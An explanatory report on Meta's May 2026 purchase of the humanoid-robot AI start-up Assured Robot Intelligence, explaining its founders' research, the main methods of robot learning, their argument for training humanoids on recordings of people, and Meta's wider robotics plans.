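# Meta's Acquisition of Assured Robot Intelligence, May 2026

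## The acquisition and the basic ideas of robot learning

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was an American start-up that developed artificial intelligence for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and usually have a torso, two arms, hands and two legs. Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought ARI on May 1, 2026, for an undisclosed price. ARI was then about a year old and had about 20 employees, all of whom moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Meta's AI research division.

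Robots have worked in factories for decades, but most of them repeat a fixed sequence of movements around parts that arrive in the same place every time. In a kitchen or a stockroom, objects aren't placed so predictably. ARI was one of several companies trying to solve this problem with robots that learn how to move from data, somewhat as a language model learns to write from text. Its founders think much of that data should come from people going about their tasks. ARI made very little of its own work public, so the value of the deal depends more on whether the founders are right than on anything Meta has announced about it.

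### What Meta bought

Bloomberg was the first to report the sale, on the day it closed. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who placed ARI "at the frontier of robotic intelligence" and described its aim as robots that can understand, predict and adapt to human behavior. Meta also confirmed the purchase to The Wall Street Journal, according to *Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (Waters, 2026), and Xiaolong Wang, one of the founders, announced it on X. Meta and AIX Ventures, an investor in ARI, declined to comment when Business Insider asked what the deal was worth, according to Index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*.

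The entire team joined Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*. Bloomberg reported that the team would work closely with Meta Robotics Studio, which develops humanoid hardware and software. Meta hired them less than three weeks before it was due to start laying off about a tenth of its workforce.

ARI's staff had been mainly in San Diego and New York, according to Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026). Wang put the headcount at about 20, according to Index.vn. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had started the company a year earlier, which is consistent with the May 2025 date in Humanoid Guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*, a summary of the Business Insider story. Chowdhry's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta* notes that AIX Ventures was the first institutional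 investor to commit money and led the group of early backers.

How much those backers invested is unclear. Company databases give different founding dates, home cities and funding figures for ARI. Fundbat's *Assured Robot Intelligence*, for example, lists a founding in April 2025, a headquarters in San Francisco and a single round of $63 million in September 2025. Neither ARI nor AIX nor Meta has confirmed the $63 million, and news reports put the company in San Diego, not San Francisco. The figure may still be right, but it is no basis for estimating what Meta paid.

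Even less is certain about the technology. ARI had a one-page website, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) found no information there about its software. The few available descriptions are one line each and don't quite match. Meta emphasized robots that anticipate people. Nick Crance, a partner at AIX, told Business Insider that ARI worked on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, meaning how robots use their hands to handle objects. ARI itself wrote of helping robots operate in "high value labor markets", a phrase reproduced in Humanoid Guide's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence for humanoid push*. These descriptions could fit a single general system or several unfinished ones. None of them includes a list of tasks, a success rate or the name of a customer.

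All this makes the deal look more like a purchase of people and expertise than of a product. Waters reads it that way, and Meta's plans for the team support this reading. A spokesperson told reporters that the newcomers would contribute to model design, robot control and "self-learning" for full-body humanoids. These are research areas, and Meta mentioned no ARI product that it meant to sell or continue. However, Wang's announcement referred to "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments", so ARI had presumably put robots or software to work somewhere, and a buyer of a whole company normally gets its code and data too. Nobody outside knows how good that code was, but the founders' earlier research is public and is the best available guide to what Meta thought it was getting.

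### The founders

Lerrel Pinto, ARI's chief executive, is a computer scientist at New York University. He became known for addressing a recurring problem in robot learning, the shortage of training data, by having robots collect and label their own. For example, a robot that grips an object and lifts can check whether the object came up, so nobody has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. MIT Technology Review's *Lerrel Pinto* credits him with what was then the world's largest robotics data set. His later research covers touch, learning on the job and cheap open-source robots. New York University's *Lerrel Pinto* lists best-paper awards at major robotics conferences in 2016, 2023 and 2024.

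Before ARI, Pinto co-founded Fauna Robotics, a New York maker of small humanoids, and left in 2025, Quartz reports. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026. His exact role there is a little unclear, since The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) names only Rob Cochran and Josh Merel as the founders. Pinto still held his academic post while running ARI. When he lectured at Rutgers University in February 2026, less than three months before the sale, Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026) introduced him as both ARI's co-founder and an assistant professor.

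Xiaolong Wang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, joined the University of California, San Diego, in 2020, and also worked as a researcher at Nvidia. UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles* mentions a Facebook Fellowship and collaborations with Facebook AI Research, as Meta's AI laboratory was then called. Wang came to robotics from computer vision, particularly work on video. His publication list includes a 2015 paper on learning to see from unlabeled videos and a 2017 paper that used television sitcoms to learn how people use the spaces around them. By 2022 he was working on robot hands that learn from videos of human hands. The list also includes two 2021 papers he wrote with Pinto, one of them about robots that keep adapting after training, so the two had worked together for at least four years before they started ARI.

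One press report names Xuxin Cheng as a third co-founder. Most coverage mentions only Pinto and Wang, though Bloomberg says the team "includes" those two co-founders, which leaves room for another. According to a home page that predates ARI, Cheng was a doctoral student in Wang's group and had a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon. The papers listed there deal with legs and balance as much as hands. They cover two-legged walking, four-legged robots that do parkour, and whole-body control, which means coordinating legs, torso and arms so that a robot stays upright while it works. That expertise complements Pinto's and Wang's work on manipulation, and full-body control is one of the things Meta wants from the team.

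### From camera to movement

Imagine a robot at a kitchen counter, with a dirty cup in front of it and an open dishwasher next to it. Its job is to put the cup in the rack.

The robot starts with its sensors. Cameras supply images, and gauges in the joints report the angle of each one. Together these readings form an observation, which engineers write as *o*. The robot then needs an action, *a*, which is just a short list of numbers. For a single arm with seven joints and a simple gripper, eight numbers are enough: a target angle for each joint, and how far to open or close the gripper. The program that turns the observation into the action is the policy. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which the letter θ (theta) stands for:

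a = π(o; θ)

Here π is the customary letter for a policy, not the number pi. The robot runs this calculation many times a second. If it does so 20 times a second and takes ten seconds to put away one cup, it makes 200 decisions, each with new images. This repetition helps because if the cup slips in the gripper, the next image shows it and the policy has a chance to respond.

A programmer could write the policy by hand, and this works well for a factory arm that always handles the same part. It is impractical in the kitchen, where the programmer would have to foresee each case and write a rule for it. The cup may be glass and nearly invisible to the camera, its handle may point the wrong way, or a plate may already be in the only convenient slot. Learning replaces the rules with a search for values of θ that make the robot behave well, and the main methods differ in their criteria for good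 behavior.

### Learning by copying

In imitation learning, good behavior is whatever the demonstrator did. Suppose that someone guides the robot through the job 100 times while a computer saves every observation along with the action that went with it. At 200 steps each, that makes 20,000 pairs. Training then looks for the weights that bring the policy's choices as close as possible to the recorded ones. In its simplest form, the quantity to make small, called the loss, is

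L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖ π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ ‖²

In the formula, N is the number of pairs, here 20,000. For pair *i*, the policy receives the recorded observation oᵢ and outputs an action. Subtracting the recorded action aᵢ gives the error. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the error in each of the eight numbers and adding the results. Σ sums this over all the pairs, and dividing by N gives the average. If the demonstrator turned the elbow by 2 degrees and the policy outputs 1, the elbow adds 1 to the sum. If the policy outputs 5, the elbow adds 9, so large errors raise the loss far more than small ones. A computer adjusts θ a little at a time, always in the direction that lowers L, until the loss stops falling.

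This works surprisingly well, but it has two well-known weaknesses, and both of them bear on how much data a robot needs.

One is that the formula rewards averages. Say that half the demonstrators took the cup by its handle, 3 centimeters to the right, and the other half took it by the rim, 3 centimeters to the left. The squared error is smallest if the hand goes straight down the middle, where it knocks the cup over. Researchers therefore often have the policy assign a probability to every possible action instead of naming a single one, and they train it to give high probability to what the demonstrators actually did:

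L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

The vertical bar means "given". Such a policy can put half its probability on the handle and half on the rim, with almost none in between, and the robot then picks one.

The other weakness is that errors build up. The policy is trained only on situations that its demonstrators got into, and competent demonstrators rarely fumble. If the policy makes a bad move in only one step out of a thousand, the chance of getting through all 200 steps without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 82%, so nearly one attempt in five goes off course. Once the robot's hand is somewhere that no demonstrator's hand ever was, the policy has no example to copy, and its next move is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the robot never recovers, and an early slip ruins every step that follows. The expected number of bad steps then grows roughly with the square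 of the task's length, so a task twice as long can have about four times as many. The usual remedy is to record recoveries as well, which requires a person to watch the robot, take over when it drifts, and add the correction to the training data.

### Driving the robot by hand

Most of these recordings have come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely. The operator might hold a pair of controllers, or move a small copy of the robot's arm while the real arm follows. Wang's group built a system around a virtual-reality headset. According to SiliconANGLE, the operator sees through the robot's cameras, which turn with the operator's head. Cheng was a joint first author of *Open-TeleVision*, a 2024 paper from the group on this kind of teleoperation.

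Teleoperation has the advantage of producing exactly the data that the formula for imitation learning requires. The images come from the robot's own cameras, and the actions are the commands its motors carried out. An ordinary video of a person loading a dishwasher contains no aᵢ. It shows the hand moving but doesn't record joint angles, and a person's arm differs from the robot's anyway.

The drawback is that every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's, and somebody also has to put the cup back on the counter after each try. A hundred ten-second demonstrations are manageable, but covering every kind of crockery, rack and kitchen this way would take far more time, even before adding other tasks such as laundry. Wang's announcement of the sale said that progress would come from human experience, "not teleoperation alone". The claim carries some weight because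 Wang's own group has built several teleoperation systems.

Teleoperation also makes robot videos harder to interpret. An Associated Press photograph in Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) shows Fauna's robot demonstrating its dexterity in New York in January 2026 while, according to the caption, someone operated it remotely. Such a demonstration shows what the robot's hands and motors can do, but not whether the robot has a policy that could do the same thing unaided.

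### Trial and error in simulation

A robot can also learn without any demonstrator. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes down a score, the reward, and the policy improves by trial and error. For the cup, the reward might be 1 at the moment when the cup stands securely in the rack and 0 the rest of the time. Training looks for the weights that make the expected total as large as possible:

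J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ ]

The reward at step *t* is rₜ, and E means the average over many attempts, since no two go exactly alike. The factor γ (gamma) is slightly less than 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its original value, so a policy scores higher if it earns the same rewards sooner. Training consists of trying varied actions, seeing which ones led to a better total than usual, and making those more likely next time.

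A robot that starts out moving at random will almost never get a cup into a dishwasher, and without a single success it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards, such as one for bringing the hand close to the cup. But if the robot earns points for as long as its hand is near the cup, it may learn to hover there forever.

Trial and error also takes an enormous number of trials, and a real robot would break many cups in the process. Researchers therefore do most of it in simulation, using a program that calculates how objects and joints move. A computer that runs 4,000 simulated kitchens at once at normal speed gathers more than five months of practice in an hour, without breaking anything. But simulated physics doesn't exactly match real physics, so a policy that has adapted to the simulator's friction may drop a real cup that is wet. Researchers commonly vary the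 friction, weights and lighting between simulated kitchens, hoping that the real kitchen will resemble one more variation. This has worked well for walking, where the main contact is between feet and floor, but it is harder for hands, which touch many kinds of objects in many ways. Wang has published work on this harder problem, including a 2022 paper, *DexPoint*, on transferring a robot hand's skills from simulation to reality.

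When Meta said that the ARI team would work on self-learning, it probably meant something like this. SiliconANGLE explains the term as trial and error, but it could also describe Pinto's robots that grade their own attempts. In practice, researchers combine the methods. They often start with copying, so that the robot succeeds some of the time, and then improve the policy by trial and error.

### One model for many tasks

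Training the robot to handle a cup would not help it fold a towel, and if every chore needed a separate policy, developers would have to make new recordings for each one. This has led to interest in robot foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The idea comes from language models, which are first trained on a vast range of text and then need only a little extra training for a particular job.

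A common design is the vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the dishwasher", and outputs movements. In the notation above, the policy becomes π(a | o, ℓ; θ), where ℓ is the instruction. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognize a cup before it controls an arm. They then train it on recordings of many tasks, often from several types of robot, and finally on a smaller set from the kitchen where the robot will work. They hope for transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. For example, a robot trained only on mugs shows modest transfer if it can also put away a wine glass.

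Different bodies make this harder. The eight numbers that drive a single arm can't control a humanoid with dozens of joints, so a model that serves both needs either a common format for actions or a separate output for each machine. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that several reports on the ARI deal name as a competitor, wants a single model that can control any robot. Its co-founder Quan Vuong described the effort at a forum covered in UC San Diego's *Embodied AI Research Takes Center Stage at San Diego Robotics Forum*. The company had to collect thousands of hours of video of robots handling everyday objects because, as the article puts it, "The internet of robotics data does not exist." Language models could draw on decades of writing that people had produced for other reasons, but almost nobody has ever recorded a robot arm's joint angles except to train a robot.

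Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) likewise says that the pace of future progress depends on high-quality training data, along with better use of foundation models and simulation. Few researchers would dispute that, but they disagree about where the data should come from. In his Rutgers lecture, "Robot Data is Not Enough Data", Pinto argued that recordings from teleoperated robots will never be sufficient by themselves, however many of them companies pay for.

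## The founders' case for humanoids that learn from people

The closest thing to a full argument that ARI published for its approach is Wang's announcement of the sale, most of which Waters reproduces. Wang wrote that the company had set out to "achieve physical AGI", and that working with customers had shown it the need for "a truly general-purpose physical agent". He expected this agent to be a humanoid. On data, he wrote that "scaling will come from learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone", and that Meta had the "key components" to make that possible.

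The announcement skips most of the reasoning, but Wang's and Pinto's talks and the papers from Wang's group fill in a good deal of it. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Customers want robots to do too many different jobs for a separate policy per job to be practical, so they need one general agent.
2. A general agent needs far more data, and more varied data, than teleoperation can supply.
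3. People already produce that data by living and working.
4. A robot shaped like a person can use the data with the least conversion.
5. Meta has the devices, computing power and models to collect the data and learn from it.

Someone can accept some of these arguments without accepting them all. A person who has given up on teleoperation may still prefer simulation, and one who favors recordings of people may still want to run the resulting policy on a wheeled robot.

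### What "physical AGI" means

TechCrunch's *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the theoretical point where AI matches or passes human intelligence in all domains. The Decoder explains Wang's "physical AGI" as general intelligence built for the real world. Pinto had described a similar ambition some years earlier, when he told MIT Technology Review he wanted household robots to do chores, elder care and rehabilitation.

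Physical AGI can reasonably be read as a single system that can do, or quickly learn, most of the physical work a person can do, including in buildings it has never seen. It wouldn't have to write essays or prove theorems. In the earlier notation, it is one policy π(a | o, ℓ; θ) that works for almost any instruction ℓ.

TechCrunch also mentions a different idea, that AI will have to train in the physical world to reach ordinary AGI. ARI's plan doesn't depend on this, because a robot could learn housework from people even if a language model became generally intelligent without ever controlling a body.

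Wang's phrase "physical AGI" describes the founders' goal, but ARI never said how fast or reliable its agent had to be to meet it. It is unclear, for example, whether a robot that manages 500 chores but drops one plate in twenty would count.

### Why one agent for many jobs

A warehouse might hire a robotics start-up to automate unpacking, then want the robot to flatten the empty boxes too. The next customer might want it to fold hospital linen. With single-task policies, the start-up has to start over for each request, so its costs grow about as fast as its sales. A general model would spread most of the training cost across all customers, leaving only the cost of adapting it to each new job. For a company of about 20 people, this could decide whether the business is viable.

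Outsiders have only Wang's word that ARI's unnamed customers pointed the company toward humanoids that learn from people. Chowdhry takes the announcement to mean that the opportunity required more infrastructure than an independent start-up could assemble. That may well be true, but founders would also be expected to say it when they sell.

In principle, the claim could be tested by giving the general model a job it has never seen and comparing how much new data it needs with how much a model built only for that job needs to become equally reliable. If the general model needed far less data across many jobs, that would support Wang. He would be wrong if most of the money turned out to be in a few high-volume tasks where specialized machines stay cheaper and more dependable.

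### Why teleoperation may not be enough

In *Robot Data is Not Enough Data*, the abstract of the lecture he gave at Columbia and Rutgers, Pinto (2026) calls robot data expensive, slow and narrow, and describes the pursuit of more of the same as "a dead end". Narrowness is probably the most serious problem, because a rich company can pay for slow and expensive work, but a policy trained on a thousand hours of teleoperation at one bench may learn little that applies elsewhere.

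Wang had seen this happen with his own headset system. According to Recall's *Modeling Humans for Humanoid Robots* (2024), a machine-made summary of a seminar he gave at Stanford, Wang said that a policy trained on the system's data could keep performing a long task but generalized poorly to new containers and objects. His emphasis seems to have changed around this time. *Learning Humanoid Robots* (Wang, 2024), the abstract for a September talk that Pinto hosted at New York University, proposed building a robot foundation model from teleoperated data. By the Stanford seminar, which Recall dates to December, Wang was arguing that controllers, teleoperation and simulation would not be enough without data from people.

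Pinto's abstract also complains that researchers "don't even know which demonstrations or labels truly matter". If that is true of robot recordings, the founders will have the same problem with recordings of people, and far more of them to sort through. Pinto also wants robots to feel through touch and to plan ahead, and he criticizes the field's fixation on "just more data". Wang's announcement, by contrast, is about scaling. The two positions are compatible if Pinto objects only to more data of the same kind, but he is asking for abilities that no amount of video would provide.

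The best evidence would come from training policies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of teleoperation and testing each on unfamiliar tasks. If the improvement fades while the robot is still unreliable, Pinto is right that teleoperation hits a wall. If success rates keep rising at a price customers will pay, teleoperation is enough, however good recordings of people may be. According to Recall's summary, Wang considered simulated data cheap but hard to use for complex tasks. If it became easier to use for those tasks, robots could move beyond teleoperation without needing recordings of people.

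### People as a source of data

*EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Wang's group with Cheng among its authors, argues that if a human counts as a special kind of robot, "8 billion robots" are already operating in all the places where we would like robots to work. The paper emphasizes the variety of this human activity even more than its volume. People work in rooms where today's robots barely fit, and they do things that an operator would struggle to do through a robot.

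The recordings are egocentric, meaning that a camera on the head captures the scene from the wearer's viewpoint, often along with hand positions. *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the group, describes a dataset of 26,824 human demonstrations collected this way and 1,552 from a teleoperated humanoid. At 30 frames a second, the frame counts come to about 28 hours of human recordings and 6 hours of robot recordings. People finished the tasks about four times as fast as the teleoperated robot did, so they produced 17 times as many demonstrations in less than five times the recording time.

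The researchers asked people to put on headsets, sit upright and perform tasks that overlapped with the robot's, with the objects placed within reach. This data was made to order, though collecting it didn't require a robot. "Human experience" suggests a much larger supply of recordings, made as people go about their lives. Such recordings would include hours of walking, talking and staring at screens, and hands would often be out of view. Somebody would have to obtain consent, discard the useless parts and label the rest. If that makes a usable hour cost about as much as an hour of teleoperation, the founders lose much of their advantage.

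### Comparing the hours

How large could the advantage be? The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to be easy to check.

A company with 1,000 teleoperators, each recording 2,000 hours a year, would collect 2 million hours of data annually. This estimate favors teleoperation because it allows no time for resetting objects or repairing robots. If another company had 100,000 people wearing recording glasses for an hour a day, it would collect 36.5 million hours a year, about 18 times as much.

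Now let *u* be the share of the glasses recordings that is usable for training. The ratio of human to robot hours is

(100,000 × 1 × 365 × u) / (1,000 × 2,000) = 18.25 · u

| Usable share | Usable hours from glasses per year | Compared with teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.5 million | 18 times as much |
| 10% | 3.65 million | 1.8 times as much |
| 5.5% | 2 million | about equal |
| 1% | 365,000 | less than a fifth |

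Nobody outside Meta knows what *u* would be for its glasses. Yang and colleagues offer a hint, though not a measurement. One of their sources was 166 hours of people doing jobs such as assembling furniture. They used only a tenth of it, partly because the labels were noisy and partly to keep this one source from dominating the mix.

Hours are also a crude measure of data. If people work four times as fast as teleoperated robots, a usable hour of human data contains about four times as many finished tasks, and the break-even share drops from 5.5% to about 1.4%. But human data contains no robot commands, so a policy may learn less from each task. 100,000 homes also differ from each other far more than 1,000 workstations do. This variety is the founders' best reason for preferring the glasses even where the hours are equal.

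At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the teleoperators would cost $40 million a year, plus the cost of their robots. Paying the glasses wearers the same wage would cost $730 million, or $200 per usable hour if a tenth of the recordings are usable. So the plan is cheap only if people would wear the glasses anyway or accept very little for the recordings.

### Why a human shape

Yang and colleagues argue that "a few geometric transforms" can approximate the difference between human and robot actions. Their model takes recent images, an instruction and the current pose of the hands, and predicts where a person's wrists and fingers would go over the next second. The robot then converts the prediction into its own movements.

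For the wrist, this starts with a change of coordinates:

p_robot = R · p_human + t

Here p_human is the predicted position of the wrist as seen from the camera, R is a rotation, and t is a shift that accounts for where the camera sits on the robot. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics then finds joint angles that put the robot's wrist at p_robot. The robot's elbow may end up in a different place from a person's, but the hand reaches the cup.

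The fingers need retargeting, which means converting a human movement into one that a robot with different proportions can perform. The researchers do this by matching fingertip positions. A small neural network takes the predicted positions and outputs commands for the robot's finger joints, with an average error of about 0.05 millimeters. That figure covers only where the fingertips are, not how hard they press.

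The less a robot's body resembles a person's, the less it can learn by copying people. Qiu and colleagues matched ten human fingertips to the ten on their robot. They note that a two-fingered gripper could copy the distance between a person's thumb and the other fingers, but they left that for future work. Such a gripper would lose most of the hand's movement. A one-armed robot has no direct way to copy somebody who holds a bottle in one hand and unscrews the cap with the other.

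The argument is also common outside ARI. UT Austin's *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), a lecture slide deck, lists access to human data as a reason to build humanoids, along with the versatility of the body. In *H1 Humanoid*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues call this access one of the key arguments for the human form, but add that differences in build and actuation between humanoids and people have made the data hard to use.

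The case for learning from people gives little reason for a robot to have legs. Qiu and colleagues kept their humanoid's lower body still, and the people they recorded were sitting down. Their method requires two arms, humanlike hands and a camera at about head height, all of which could sit on a wheeled base. Wang's argument for legs is based on floor space rather than data. According to Recall, he told the Stanford audience that wheeled robots often need a wide base to stay balanced, which makes them awkward in small homes. Critics of humanoids dispute the need for legs.

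A fair test would be to train policies from the same recordings for a humanoid, a wheeled robot with humanlike hands and a wheeled robot with grippers, then count how many teleoperated demonstrations each needed to reach the same success rate. If both wheeled robots needed many more than the humanoid, the founders' case for the full human shape would be strong. If only the robot with grippers did, the result would support humanlike hands rather than the full human shape.

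### What Meta would add

Press accounts of the announcement don't specify which "key components" Wang had in mind. The obvious candidates are Meta's glasses and headsets, its data centers and its AI models. SiliconANGLE suggests using the glasses for a better-equipped form of teleoperation, in which the wearer watches through a robot's cameras and steers its arms with Meta's wristband. The same devices could also record human experience, and Wang's emphasis on that experience makes recording the more likely attraction.

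Qiu and colleagues had already shown that consumer equipment is good enough to record hands. One of their setups combined a headset, either Meta's Quest 3 or Apple's Vision Pro, with a stereo camera on a 3D-printed holder. This supports the founders' case for human data more than their case for Meta, since any laboratory can buy a headset. Meta would make a difference only if it gathered recordings, with the wearers' permission, on a scale that rivals couldn't match by paying contractors, and if its robots were measurably better as a result.

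### The part left for teleoperation

By saying "not teleoperation alone", Wang concedes that robots will still need some data of their own. His group used such data in its papers too. Yang and colleagues trained their model on human video, then fine-tuned it on teleoperated demonstrations from a simulated humanoid, 100 for each of 12 tasks. Qiu and colleagues mixed robot demonstrations with human ones.

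Georgia Tech's *Robot Learning from Embodied Human Data*, another set of slides, proposes that robots learn what to do from human video and how to do it from teleoperation. Wang's Stanford seminar described a similar approach. According to Class Central's outline, *Modeling Humans for Humanoid Robots*, a model trained on human video handles navigation and manipulation, while teleoperation and imitating human motion help develop low-level control.

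The founders disagree with companies that rely on teleoperation about how much training data should come from robots and how much from people. Their case depends largely on whether a robot needs its own demonstrations once or for every task. If a few hundred are enough to adapt a model to a new body, people can supply nearly all the remaining data. But if every new task takes another 100, a customer with an unusual job still has to wait while somebody teleoperates a robot through it, which is much the same problem that made ARI want a general agent.

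## Meta's plan for humanoid robots and the ARI team's part in it

Meta had been working on humanoids for well over a year when it bought ARI. Wang and Pinto wanted a general-purpose agent and looked for the data to train one, while Meta's executives thought robots could make use of the company's existing headsets, smart glasses, AI models and hardware division, which was losing billions of dollars.

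### The February 2025 memo

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees about the new robotics group in a February 2025 memo. The group would research and develop "consumer humanoid robots with a goal of maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", according to Reuters' *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots, memo shows* (2025). Llama was Meta's main family of AI models at the time. Bosworth put the group in Reality Labs, the division that develops the Quest headsets and Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Reality Labs had lost about $5 billion in the previous quarter.

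Bloomberg first reported the plan, in a story The Edge Malaysia republished as *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025). Marc Whitten, who had just resigned as chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, would lead the humanoid group and could hire about 100 engineers that year. Meta's executives thought the safety stakes were lower for humanoids than for cars, but that homes would be harder to work in than city streets because they are less standardized. The group planned to start with household chores. It also planned to develop tools for safety problems, such as a person's hand getting caught in a joint or a robot running out of power halfway through a task.

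Whitten's senior colleagues came partly from robotics and partly from Meta's glasses business. Meta hired Sangbae Kim, a well-known roboticist, from MIT. Bosworth persuaded Jinsong Yu, who had designed the software for Meta's Orion augmented-reality glasses, to join the group instead of retiring. Ning Li, who had been at Meta for 15 years, took charge of engineering. Li-Chen Miller joined in the fall of 2025 after more than three years running wearable projects that included Orion and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, according to DIGITIMES. This team has experience fitting cameras, batteries and computers into products people will have in their homes, which is useful for selling a household robot.

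The name Meta Robotics Studio appeared soon after the memo. The vacancies listed beside Meta's advert for a *Robotics Research Engineer, Reality Labs Research* include a Studio job posted on June 6, apparently in 2025. In another advert, Meta says the Studio is hiring for robot hardware, system software, machine perception and AI. The Studio is probably the group from Bosworth's memo under a later name, judging by the dates and the similar purpose.

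### Supplying other robot makers

People who described the plan to Bloomberg said Meta would build its own humanoid hardware, but its larger ambition was to make AI, sensors and software for robots that other companies would manufacture and sell. They compared this to what Google's Android operating system and Qualcomm's chips did for phones. Meta had started talking to Unitree Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, and Figure AI, an American one. It had no immediate plan for a Meta-branded robot but might consider one later.

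Bosworth explained the plan to the journalist Alex Heath in September 2025. Meta was building a humanoid that employees called Metabot, but Bosworth said, "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers". Meta would develop a software blueprint on its own robot and then let any company use it, "as long as your robot meets these specs".

The specs matter because a single model can't easily control very different bodies. If every licensed robot had, say, the same camera arrangement and a hand with the same minimum set of movements, Meta could train one model for all of them. Manufacturers would give up some design freedom but avoid the cost of developing a robot foundation model.

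Meta based its case for being the supplier on work it had already paid for. In the memo, Bosworth pointed to hand tracking, low-bandwidth computing and always-on sensors, all of which glasses and headsets need and a robot could also use. More than a year before the ARI deal, Meta's executives also believed that data from the company's devices could speed up the whole industry, which is close to the founders' argument.

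How Meta would earn money from this is less clear. Engadget's *Meta wants to become the Android of robotics* describes software licensing as the likely business. Bosworth was less specific, writing that robotics would add value to Meta AI and to the company's mixed- and augmented-reality programs. These can be quite different businesses, as Android shows. Google gives the basic system away and earns its money from search, advertising and the app store. The choice would matter to robot makers, because a license fee raises the price of each robot, while a free system might come with conditions about Meta's assistant and the data the robot collects.

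There is less evidence so far for the Qualcomm half of the comparison. Bosworth told Heath that several companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, were already competing to supply the main chips for humanoids, and that Meta was "considering all those pieces". SiliconANGLE speculates that Meta could adapt one of its own AI chips for robots and sell it. The prototype Meta later built uses an Nvidia computer.

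### Why Bosworth blames the software

Bosworth said in the same interview, which Heath published as *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* (2025), "I don't think the hardware is the hard part." He added that hardware was also difficult, but software was the bottleneck. The title refers to his comparison with Meta's spending on augmented reality, which Heath took to mean billions of dollars.

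Bosworth used Heath's glass of water as an example. He said robots can stand, run and do flips because the ground is "a super stable thing", but a robot that reached for the glass would probably crush it or spill the water.

Bosworth said that humanoids lack the "sensor loop" needed to pull keys out of a jeans pocket without looking, as a person can. In such a loop, the hand feels what is happening, the software responds and the hand feels the result, many times a second. "So you have to build that data set", Bosworth concluded, which means the bottleneck is partly data and sensors, not only software.

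Bosworth was skeptical of Tesla for the same reason. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but Bosworth said of its robots, "I can't figure out how they're going to get robotic data." The same question applies to Meta. It sells glasses with cameras, which could record what hands do but not what they feel. Wang and Pinto had spent years on both halves of this problem, which would explain why Meta wanted them.

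One reason for some caution about the diagnosis is that a company that hopes to license software has an interest in software being the scarce part. Bosworth also said that a robot hand doesn't need 23 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) and that two thumbs would be enough. A simpler hand would be easier to build but less like a human one, and the founders' method works best when the two are similar.

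Bosworth's solution was a "world model" that the robotics group was building with MSL. It would do the simulation needed to "animate a dexterous hand". Bosworth said Meta wouldn't be in robotics without MSL.

### V-JEPA 2 and planning by prediction

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next. A robot with a world model can compare the predicted results of many actions and carry out the best one, whereas a policy goes straight from an observation to an action. In June 2025, Meta released a world model called V-JEPA 2, short for Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). It was meant to help robots and other agents "understand the physical world and predict how it will respond to their actions" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push*).

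Training began with more than a million hours of internet video and no robots. The researchers hid parts of each clip and trained the model to fill them in. They didn't ask for the missing pixels, since a model that has to predict every leaf on a tree spends most of its effort on things that don't matter to a robot. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part of the clip, v, into a long list of numbers that summarizes it. A second network, the predictor P, uses that summary to guess the summary of the hidden part, h. Training reduces the gap between the guess and the real thing:

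L = ‖ P(E(v)) − E′(h) ‖

Here E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly and receives the whole clip. Without a precaution like this, the two networks could get a perfect score by giving every video the same summary.

At this point the model could predict how a scene might continue, but it had no notion of a robot's actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection of teleoperated robot-arm data. For each moment, the predictor received the summary of the camera image (z), the position of the arm (s) and the action (a), and had to predict the summary of the next image:

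zₜ₊₁ ≈ P(zₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Each action consisted of seven numbers: three for how far the hand moved, three for how it turned and one for the gripper. Nobody had to label which attempts had succeeded.

To put a cup somewhere, the robot needs a photograph of the cup already in place. The encoder turns this photograph into a summary, z_goal, and the planner looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to it:

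distance(a) = ‖ P(zₜ, sₜ, a) − z_goal ‖

It tries 800 random actions, keeps the best few, tries another 800 similar to those, and does this ten times. The arm makes the best move found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

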